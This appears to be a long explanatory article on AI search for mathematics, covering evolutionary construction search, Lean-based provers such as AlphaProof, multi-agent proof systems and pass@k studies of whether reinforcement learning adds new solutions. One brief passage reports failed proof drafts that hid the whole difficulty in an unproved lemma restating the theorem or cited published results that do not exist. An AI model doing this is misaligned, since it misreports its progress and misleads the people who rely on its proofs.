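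Computers often solve an easier version of the problem first, in which lines can have fractional weights and the weights of the lines through each square must add up to at least 1. Suppose there are three squares, and each pair shares a line, but no line passes through all three. Giving each of those three lines a weight of ½ solves the easier version with a total weight of 1.5, while the original problem needs two lines. The ratio of 2 to 1.5, about 1.33, is called the integrality gap, and a large gap shows that the easier version's answer can be far from the true one. No published set of squares had a gap above 1.5. The automated search found a set of 20 squares that needs four lines but a total weight of only 2.6, which gives a gap of 20/13, or about 1.54.

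For each problem, Ajwani and colleagues tried 27 combinations of three ways to encode the objects, three kinds of local change and three ways to rank candidates, running each combination for 24 hours. In the squares problem, nine combinations reached exactly 1.5. Only one exceeded it, after 22 minutes, and it made no further progress. On the other two problems, the search did not beat the known results. Despite considerable effort, they could not get Wagner's method to produce anything but trivial arrangements here.

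The transformer contributed little. Its samples accounted for none of the 78 improvements in the first problem, one of 221 in the second and one of 64 in the third. Random starting objects and local search produced the rest. A transformer with seven times as many parameters did no better in one test and slightly worse in two.

These figures may understate the transformer's value. It supplied only 16 candidates after each round of training, and any improvement that local search made to one of them would count as a gain from local search. All 27 combinations included the transformer, so they do not show how well the search would have done without it. Still, like the circle packings, the figures suggest that a good local search can produce most of the improvement.

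Changing the search space helped more than using a larger model. An expert replaced free placement of squares with a "staircase" pattern, which builds the squares from carefully arranged intervals and makes it easier to prove that many lines are necessary. Searching within this pattern raised the gap to 14/9, or about 1.556. Ajwani and colleagues conclude that the automated search could not have left the region where it started, even with more computing. Adding random starting arrangements did not help either, because they were too similar to one another.

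How much AlphaEvolve benefits from a stronger language model depends on the problem. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a fairly easy problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, beating the published bound for a few dollars. On Nikodym sets, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Using both models sometimes worked better than using the strong one alone, perhaps because the cheaper model's ideas added variety. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, which also suggests that many such problems do not need the strongest models.

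These experiments compare language models with one another. None replaces the language model with random code changes given equal compute, so we can't tell from them how much any language model adds. Random changes would mostly produce programs that don't run, but a well-designed local search is a stronger alternative, as the 32-circle case shows.

### New objects, familiar ideas

Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were "already within reach of current mathematics" but that nobody had taken the time to find, because they need the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. AlphaEvolve did much better when an expert in the subject wrote the prompt.

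The work on Kakeya sets is an example. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to build one from as few points as possible, again in a grid where arithmetic wraps around. For three-dimensional grids with *p* points along each side, AlphaEvolve found a set of ¼*p*³ + ⅞*p*² − ⅛ points for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The earlier bound had the same first two terms but a less precise last term. Two other AI systems then proved the formula and turned the proof into one that a computer could check, so the result holds for infinitely many grids, although AlphaEvolve had tested only some.

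In four dimensions, after simple changes of variable, the new set matched the published one except within a three-dimensional slice, where the two were still similar. Georgiev and colleagues had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, but its language model may have been trained on that paper or related work.

An object found by search can lead people to new ideas. AlphaEvolve's first Nikodym sets in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. Mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. This gave a better construction than AlphaEvolve's and led to a separate paper by Tao. Objects can also complete general proofs. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find structures that strengthen theorems about how hard it is to solve certain problems even approximately. Google DeepMind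 (2026) lists improved bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can be before some pattern must appear in it.

Ju and Dong point out that all these systems depend on a scoring program and do not try to form concepts that connect different areas of mathematics. In one surprising case, people supplied the concept afterwards. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were studying the possible orders of a deck of *n* cards. Swapping cards leads from one order to another, and the orders that lie between two given ones form a network called a Bruhat interval. AlphaEvolve searched overnight for intervals with a high value of a certain measure of complexity.

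According to Quanta Magazine, the search produced about 50 lines of code. Ellenberg noticed that when the number of cards was a power of 2, the code shrank to about five lines, short enough to analyse by hand. The intervals it described contained enormous high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had asked for and the score did not measure. Williamson said mathematicians had overlooked this structure for 50 years.

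## Does search find new proofs, and what does it add to the model?

A scoring program can rank one packing of circles above another, but a proof verifier only determines whether a proof is complete and correct. A search for proofs can therefore have little guidance until it succeeds, even with an exact verifier.

### Proving as search

Many AI systems write their proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Lean represents an unfinished proof as a list of goals, which are statements still to be proved, each with the assumptions available for proving it. This list is the state of the search. A move is a tactic, a short command that proves a goal or replaces it with others. When no goals remain, Lean checks the whole proof.

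Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, give an example in which the theorem is that for every whole number *n* there is a larger prime. A tactic defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, where *n*! is the product of the numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 5, *n*! + 1 is 121 and *p* is 11. The proof must then show that *p* is prime, which follows from its definition, and that *p* is larger than *n*. The second is true because every number from 2 to *n* divides *n*! and so leaves a remainder of 1 when divided into *n*! + 1.

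The theorem does not mention factorials. Because a tactic can introduce any expression, the branching factor has no limit.

When a tactic splits a goal into several, the prover also has to close all of them, just as a player in a game needs an answer to every move the opponent could make. If the prover closes each of five goals 80% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes the proof about a third of the time.

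Every game of Go produces a result to learn from, but most failed proof attempts run out of time, and a near miss looks much like a hopeless attempt. The statement to be proved may even be false. Liu adds that a research problem may be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms, as with the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search and training to Lean. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads the current goals, generates possible tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

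The network generates six tactics for each new state. Lean rejects those that do not work, and the program merges those that lead to the same state. The search depends heavily on this small sample, as the settings in Hubert and colleagues' supplement show. The search raises each tactic's prior to the power 1/200, which turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.0001 into 0.955, so an unlikely tactic is weighted almost the same as a likely one once it is in the tree. But a tactic with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has only a 0.6% chance of being among the first six. This sampling is a soft form of pruning that corrects mistakes very slowly, because the network generates six more tactics only after about 2,150 visits to the state, and has generated only about 66 in total after 100,000 visits.

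When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof's search favours the part that looks hardest, since work on the others is wasted if that part fails. AlphaProof scores a split by its longest branch, so two branches of six steps each score better than branches of ten and two, although both proofs take 12 steps. This scoring encourages it to divide problems evenly. Because there is no opponent, AlphaProof can keep a single tree for the whole attempt and never has to commit to a move.

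AlphaProof's network first trained on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. It then trained on its own proofs, which required many different theorems to attempt, and people had written few in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, with multiple versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, 60% were right at the first attempt. But a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. The network learned from the proofs and disproofs it found, and the program discarded failed attempts. This stage used many of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, for a combined total of about 80,000 days.

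A network that learns only from successes learns nothing from a problem it can't solve. AlphaProof therefore trains on easier variants of that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of them, including special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas. A copy of the network trains on these variants while it keeps trying the original. Each variant it solves can make useful steps more probable, so it may eventually find a proof that it couldn't find at first.

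AlphaProof used this method at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. Each took two to three days. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and Gemini had generated 500 possible answers for each problem that asked for an answer as well as a proof. Two combinatorics problems remained unsolved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

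Hubert and colleagues also measured how much search and test-time training helped on problems from past Olympiads and from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Times are for one TPU.

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad problems solved, % | Putnam problems solved, % |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training, 50 days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
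| Test-time training, 500 days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

Test-time training solved more problems than search, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search. Increasing search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 360, added 10.5 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. If the gains continued at the same rate per doubling, search alone would reach about 52% with 50 days and 56% with 500 days. This is a guess from two data points, and returns may well diminish, but it suggests that much of test-time training's apparent advantage could come from the extra compute.

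The effect of the main training is clearer. The final network solved about 30% of the Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, while earlier versions solved fewer, even with far more search. Hubert and colleagues did not report how the network performs without search.

The benefit also varied by subject. Extending the search to 12 hours raised the success rate from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. With 500 days of test-time training, the success rate in combinatorics rose only to 20.3%.

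### Writing whole proofs and revising them

A program can also write a complete proof, run it through Lean and revise it in response to the error messages. This is still a search, but each step goes from one full draft to the next, usually without branching. The program can get feedback before the proof is finished by marking a gap with the word "sorry", and Lean then reports the goals that remain open there.

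In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple theorem-proving system around general-purpose language models. On 100 Putnam problems, each model they used proved only around 5% in 20 independent attempts without feedback. Letting the model revise its proof helped most, followed by notes on earlier attempts, then tools for searching Mathlib and the web. With Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds of revision, the system proved 54.7% of the full set of Putnam problems. The average cost across all their test sets was $12.60 per problem. AlphaProof needed 500 TPU-days per problem for a similar score on its own selection of Putnam problems, though with an older and much more specialised model.

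Much of this improvement may have come from better Lean code rather than new mathematical ideas. Requena and colleagues say the main difficulty was writing code that compiles. Notes and search tools reduced errors in names by 53% and syntax errors by 26%. A model that can explain a proof in English may still need many rounds to express it in Lean.

Open problems are a better test of whether the search finds new proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Erdős problems that people had stated in Lean. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on failures.

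One of the nine, problem 125, concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only those digits in base 4. The question is whether the share of whole numbers up to *N* that are such sums stays above some fixed positive level, however large *N* gets. The system proved that it does not. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof's tree search proved all but one of the goals in a draft. The language model then split the remaining goal into three lemmas, using the fact that some powers of 3 are close to powers of 4, and AlphaProof proved those too.

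This was the full version of the system, in which several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro share a pool of drafts and can call on AlphaProof. Since Lean gives no score to an unfinished proof, a cheaper model compares drafts and gives them Elo ratings, which the system uses to choose which drafts to develop. The basic version has neither the pool nor AlphaProof. It runs independent copies of the loop in which Gemini writes, Lean checks and Gemini revises. With 100 attempts per problem, it also solved all nine. The full version cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on the others.

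Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the basic loop with smaller language models solved any of the nine problems. This shows that much depends on the model. Tree search isn't necessarily the worse method, because AlphaProof's network is small and specialised. A fair test would use the same model for both methods. Tsoukalas and colleagues also compared the versions only on problems that the full version had solved, which favours that version. The basic loop might have solved others that the full version missed.

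When the full version failed, its best drafts often left the whole difficulty in one unproved lemma that restated the theorem. Telling the model not to do this did not help. Other drafts relied on published results that do not exist. Lean never accepted these drafts as proofs, but a learned verifier might have.

By late 2026, language models that revise their proofs had overtaken specialised tree search. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, from May, notes that tree search over single tactics came first and that some later provers replaced it with the model's own reasoning. On October 29, four models were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). One of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took under six minutes and $0.56 per problem. According to Epoch AI, the test has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and a model gets up to 40 turns with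 tools for running code and searching Mathlib. By August, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved all 672 Putnam problems in a standard collection, taking about six hours and $74 per problem. These are proofs of known theorems, so even perfect scores do not show that a system can find new ones.

### A proposer and a checker in ordinary language

Lean's library covers only a small part of research mathematics, which limits the results a prover can build on. Systems that write in ordinary language can use any published result, but they must rely on a learned verifier. Aletheia, the agent Google DeepMind ran on 700 Erdős problems, writes a proof, checks it with a language model and revises it.

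Aletheia answered only 13 of the 700 problems as intended, and only five of those solutions seemed new. Feng and colleagues think none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and they compare some to exercises for graduate students. The most substantial was the solution to problem 1051, which Aletheia and several mathematicians later generalised in a paper.

The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions that Aletheia found in the literature, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open. For the same reasons, this yield is not directly comparable to the 2.5% of AlphaProof Nexus, which used a later model on a different selection of problems.

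A loop can also magnify a verifier's errors, because each retry gives a wrong proof another chance to pass. Excluding the 12 ambiguous answers and the 63 that were technically correct, Aletheia returned wrong answers to 137 of the remaining 625 problems, or 22%. A verifier that accepts only 5% of wrong proofs would produce about this rate if the loop made five independent attempts at each problem.

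Rethlas, an open-source system that Liu describes, tries to reduce such errors by separating the author from the referee. The author, a language model, keeps its notes and failed approaches from one round to the next. The referee starts fresh each time and receives only the finished draft and its references, so the reasoning behind the draft cannot influence it. The referee accepts a proof only if it finds no errors or gaps. The author may search the literature only in every second round, so that it also spends time working on the problem independently.

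### Groups of agents that share facts

Rethlas mostly follows one approach at a time, and the author has to reread the whole draft in every round. Danus divides the work among three to nine agents. A main agent plans and assigns tasks but does no mathematics. Each worker tries to prove a small statement, and a separate verifier judges the result. Statements that pass go into a shared graph, which records how the facts depend on each other. Other workers can then use a fact without reading its proof. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

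The shared facts work like the clues in rerooted tree search, because the difficulty of finding a lemma no longer multiplies the difficulty of the steps that follow.

In one five-day run on a problem about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, Danus collected 3,157 facts, with chains of up to 54 facts. The final proof needed 499 of them. A proof with so many parts is vulnerable to an unreliable verifier. If each fact independently had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 39% chance of at least one error among the 499.

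Liu and colleagues therefore developed a stricter verifier, OSVerify. One agent looks for possible errors in a proof and another decides whether each is real. They compared OSVerify with a majority vote of 16 judges on solutions to research problems, using a deliberately weak model. When each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct proofs, the majority vote caught 35.9% of the incorrect proofs and OSVerify caught 58.0%.

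Pharos is a version of Danus for stronger models. Its workers spend one to two hours on each fact, compared with about ten minutes in Danus, and the main agent keeps a record of possible routes to the proof. In the 20-hour run that found a new proof in algebraic geometry, Pharos explored seven routes and proved 273 facts, but used only four in the final proof. When experts gave it hints at the start, it found the same proof in under 12 hours.

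### The same model with and without a search system

Liu's November 2026 notes compare these systems with the same or a similar model used alone through its web interface.

| Problem | Model alone | Model with the system |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| A conjecture about matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: did not finish | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
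| Tangent classes of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus with GPT-5.5: solution in about 5 days |
| The Manin constant conjecture in number theory | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | Rethlas with GPT-6 Astra and OSVerify: proof without human help |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra Pro, guided by experts: no solution | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

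Liu, who helped build the systems, selected these few cases and describes the notes as biased. The table gives outcomes rather than success rates. It also does not compare the two at equal compute, since Danus ran seven workers for about 50 active hours on the tangent classes. The first proof in the table was also flawed because it cited a survey whose version of a theorem left out the part the proof needed.

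The tangent-class problem is still good evidence that search can find a proof the model had not seen. The mathematician Ronnie Cheng had just proved the result and delayed posting the paper so that Liu could test the systems on it. Danus found a proof while Cheng's was unpublished, after GPT-5.5 Pro alone had made no progress and three runs of Rethlas, a simple loop, had failed.

Some of the ideas came from people rather than the systems. For the matroid polynomials, Rethlas produced the one counterexample it was asked for. The mathematicians who studied the counterexample turned its construction into a general method, gave it a geometric interpretation and used it to refute a second conjecture, which Rethlas had not been given.

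In another project, two mathematicians used Pharos on two apparently separate problems, one about networks of shortest paths and the other about colliding particles. One of them suggested that the problems might share a framework. Within an hour, Pharos used the mathematics of classical mechanics to write a definition that covered both, which Claude Fable 5.1 alone had failed to do.

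## Does training or sampling give a language model solutions it did not already have?

Rethlas, Danus and Pharos search with a trained language model, and part of its training was also a kind of search. The model sampled several answers to each of many problems, a verifier marked them right or wrong, and training made the right ones more probable. This form of reinforcement learning resembles AlphaZero's loop, with repeated sampling in place of tree search. In chess and Go, the loop made rare moves routine. Researchers disagree about whether it does the same for language models or only makes them more reliable on problems that the base model could already solve.

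### The pass@k test

The usual experiment gives the base model and the trained model *k* attempts each at every problem and compares their pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

Suppose a test has three problems. The base model solves problem A once in 1,000 attempts, problem B never, and problem C once in 100. Training raises the success rate on A to one in two and leaves B at zero. It also makes the model's answers less varied, and C drops to zero.

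| Attempts per problem | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 54.4% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores about 45 times as high as the base model. As the number of attempts, *k*, grows, the base model catches up because training only made an existing solution to A more likely. It then overtakes the trained model because training removed the ability to solve C. If training had taught the model to solve B and kept its ability to solve C, the trained model would have stayed ahead however large *k* became.

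Researchers usually sample more than *k* answers per problem to reduce the effect of luck. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes a correct one is 1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*). With three correct answers in 1,000, for example, pass@100 is about 27%.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was the same for programming problems and questions about images.

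They also checked which problems each model solved. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved, at least once, 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong school students. The trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its base model had not and missed four that the base model had solved.

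Longer training widened the gap. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

However, the base model did not always do better. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on these problems, three still scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on an easier test. The more consistent result is that training more than doubled pass@1 but barely changed pass@256.

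The same study tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model scored well above its base model at every *k* tested. A small model can therefore learn solutions it did not have if another model supplies them.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) allowed far more attempts: 4,096 or 8,192 for most mathematics problems and between 1,024 and 16,384 for other tasks. They counted the problems each model solved at least once.

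| Trained model | Solved before and after training | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Training made single attempts more accurate, but every model lost more solvable problems than it gained. On a hard graph-colouring task, one trained model was right 96% of the time on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

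Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a problem on average once in 8,192 attempts both before and after training, and is tested with 8,192 attempts at each stage, the problem has a 23% chance of being counted as a gain and a 23% chance of being counted as a loss. Because chance produces gains and losses equally often, it cannot explain why losses exceed gains for every model. The mathematics tests also left little room for gains, since the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had already solved 1,411 of the 1,547 problems and training could add at most 136.

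### Sampling the base model differently

If training mostly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling the base model differently should have much the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which aims to produce each complete answer with a probability proportional to *p*<sup>α</sup>, where *p* is the answer's probability under the base model. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

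Lowering a language model's temperature also favours the most probable tokens, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first leads to a single complete answer with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. The second beginning is more probable overall (0.6), so sharpening each choice separately with α = 4 selects it 84% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers instead, which gives the first beginning a weight of 0.4⁴ and the second 3 × 0.2⁴. It therefore selects the first beginning, which leads to the most probable complete answer, 84% of the time.

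No program can compute these powers for every possible answer, so Karan and Du's program starts with a draft, picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then chooses at random between the new version and the old one, with odds that depend on their probabilities. After enough repetitions, the drafts follow the intended distribution. The method needs no training or verifier. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics test and beat it on a programming test, and its answers were more varied.

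*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later tested power sampling on three other base models and found much smaller gains than Karan and Du had. On the same mathematics test, power sampling raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, compared with about 13 for reinforcement learning. With one of these models, eight runs of power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while eight runs of ordinary sampling solved 408. On harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and more answers stopped before reaching a result or got stuck in repetition.

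Zhang and colleagues then looked for the choices that made the trained model better. They had the base model write the solutions, but wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way. On 120 AIME problems, these replacements raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised its accuracy to 13.2%.

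The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution but needed help with a small number of decisions. A few such decisions can make a solution very hard to find by sampling, because their low probabilities multiply, as in the *d*/π bound for tree search. The experiment still depends on training, since the program needs the trained model's output at every step to determine where to intervene.

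### Evidence that training can add solutions

ProRL, one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested, comes from a 2025 project designed to show that longer training expands what a model can solve. Training usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. ProRL's training periodically resets that starting point to the current model, so the model can keep changing. Its developers argue that base models catch up only in fields where they were already thoroughly trained, and that reinforcement learning can add much more elsewhere. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash*.

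The counts give their argument some support. Of the 48 problems that ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics, and on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, it was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts. But it also lost 113 problems outside mathematics. Part of its advantage on puzzles may come from learning the expected format, since it had trained on this collection of puzzles. The base model often wrote its answers in a form that the checking program rejected, so Wu and colleagues made the checker more flexible before comparing the two models.

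*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base models, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. However, the comparison stopped at 16 attempts. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a solution on each attempt would find it within 16 attempts only 1.6% of the time.

#### Combining skills

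Wu and colleagues suggest that training helped with the three puzzles because each requires many small operations, which the base model can often do individually but rarely gets all right in one attempt. Suppose a model colours each of 20 vertices correctly 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it colours the whole graph correctly about once in 1,250 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 95% per vertex raises the success rate for the whole graph to 36%.

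For a graph with 20 vertices, the base model will still catch up after a few thousand attempts. With 100 vertices and a 70% chance of handling each one correctly, it would succeed about three times in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts, too rarely for any experiment to show it catching up. A trained model with a 99% chance per vertex would succeed 37% of the time. Training can therefore make a practically unreachable solution common without teaching the model any new operation.

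Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, acknowledge that several studies report new abilities from reinforcement learning, but say the gains are usually modest or depend on partial credit or specially designed training. In ordinary training on a puzzle, the model receives the starting position and a growing list of its own moves, and has to work out the current position from them. Yuan and Xie propose giving it the current position after each move instead.

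This raised the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model, trained with the same algorithm, from 2.5% to 76.1% in Sokoban and from 0.2% to 75.0% in Futoshiki, a number puzzle. Ordinary training can therefore fail because of how researchers present the problem. The figures compare two training methods, so they do not show whether the base model could have solved the same puzzles after thousands of attempts.

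#### Partial credit

A verifier that only accepts or rejects finished answers provides no training signal until the model produces a correct one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether partial credit removes this obstacle. In one experiment, the task was to produce a particular film quotation, which one small model did in about 0.5% of its attempts before training. Rewarding only the exact quotation raised this to 10%, while rewarding closeness to it, measured by the number of edits still needed, raised it to nearly 50%.

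Their other task was an AIME problem asking how many pairs of whole numbers *x* and *y* from −100 to 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The left side factors into (3*x* + 2*y*)(4*x* − 3*y*). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 51. Both sets include *x* = *y* = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A language model acting as judge gave partial credit for each of five intermediate results. Clay and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: one first trained on the solution, one left unchanged, and one trained to avoid the solution.

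| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward for the answer only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unchanged | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unchanged model learned to combine partial results into solutions that differed from the one in the other model's training data. Clay and colleagues conclude that partial credit can teach behaviours that have negligible probability in the base model, but their figures support a weaker claim. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so by the pass@k test it already had the solution. The model that started at 0% stayed at 0%, although its average score for partial results rose to about 0.6.

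The judge could also give accurate partial credit because Clay and colleagues already knew the solution and could specify its parts. Nobody has a list of the solution's parts for an unsolved problem, and a learned judge of partial results would make the same kinds of errors as any imperfect verifier.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, work out mathematically how much the cost of training depends on the base model. They call the limit they find the base model barrier. Their proofs use a simplified language model with four main assumptions:

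- Training adjusts only the last layer of the network, so the model cannot learn new ways of representing a problem.
- Each problem has exactly one correct answer, a sequence of *N* tokens.
- There is a setting of the last layer that scores every correct next token higher than all the alternatives by at least a fixed margin, γ, as long as the preceding tokens are correct.
- The verifier rewards only a complete, correct answer.

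Suppose the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α. Training can then reduce the model's error to ε with a number of verifier calls that grows roughly as (1/α + 1/ε)/γ². If α is 1 in 1,000, the first term is 1,000, so the number of calls is moderate. If the base model does no better than guessing among *v* possible tokens at each position, α is 1/*v*<sup>*N*</sup> for an answer of *N* tokens. With ten possible tokens at each position and an answer of 20 tokens, the first term is 10<sup>20</sup>.

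To reduce its overall error below 1%, a model has to improve on the 1% of problems where its base model gives the right answer the lowest probability. If the base model is only guessing on those problems, training on them takes an exponential amount of computation, even if the base model does well on all the others.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that every training method needs about this many calls to the verifier on some problems. Better pre-training doesn't help unless it uses enough worked examples for the base model to reach the desired accuracy by itself. Yuan and Xie describe a related result by Foster and others. If training penalises a model for moving away from its base model, the running time of training depends either on how well the base model already covers the best answers or on a search that requires exponential computation.

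If a verifier checks each token as the model writes it, the number of tries no longer grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten options per token, the model can try them for the first token, keep the right one and move on to the second, so 20 tokens take at most 200 tries instead of 10<sup>20</sup>. The base model only has to give each correct token a reasonable probability once the earlier ones are correct, even if the whole answer is very unlikely.

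Real problems can be easier or harder than these assumptions imply. A theorem usually has many proofs, and each can be worded in many ways, so a model is more likely to produce some correct proof than any one particular text. Practice on easier problems can also help with a hard one, as it did when AlphaProof trained on variants of Olympiad problems. But a verifier that recognises every correct step is rarely available. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful for the proof.

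### How much can a large *k* tell us?

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would include the right one 99.97% of the time. Language models do not spread their guesses evenly, but the base models in Wu and colleagues' study gave a wider range of answers than the trained ones, which makes lucky guesses more likely. With 8,192 attempts, ProRL's base model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 and ProRL (version 1) solved 25. A few lucky guesses could account for that difference. Wu and colleagues cite Wen and others, who counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct and found that training looked more beneficial on this measure.

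Guessing does not explain all the results. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the AIME problems that each model solved in under 5% of its attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could clearly judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The base models also caught up in programming, where a guess would rarely pass all the tests.

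The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, while the models that solved open problems in 2026 are much larger and have had far more reinforcement learning. The evidence on size is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' study, the 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer problems than the smaller ones but also gained few, and Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained one even at 32 billion. ProRL's base model had already learned from a much stronger model's solutions, so the comparison does not measure what reinforcement learning could add to a model trained only on human text.

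Training also gives a model far fewer attempts at each problem than the test does. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run with 1,000 steps and 4,096 answers per step on about 53,000 problems, which is about 77 attempts per problem. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and does not improve, the run has only a 7% chance of producing a correct answer to it. A base model that catches up with the trained model after 1,000 attempts has had about 13 times as many tries at the problem as this run would have given it.

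Sheng and colleagues also found that much of the work in such a run is search. They trained a fresh copy of the base model only on the answers from the last of the 1,000 steps, without marking which were correct. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the base model had scored 72 points below the fully trained model, averaged over 1 to 32 attempts, but the copy came within one point of it. Learning from good answers took little compute, but the fully trained model had needed many rounds of sampling and training before it could produce them.

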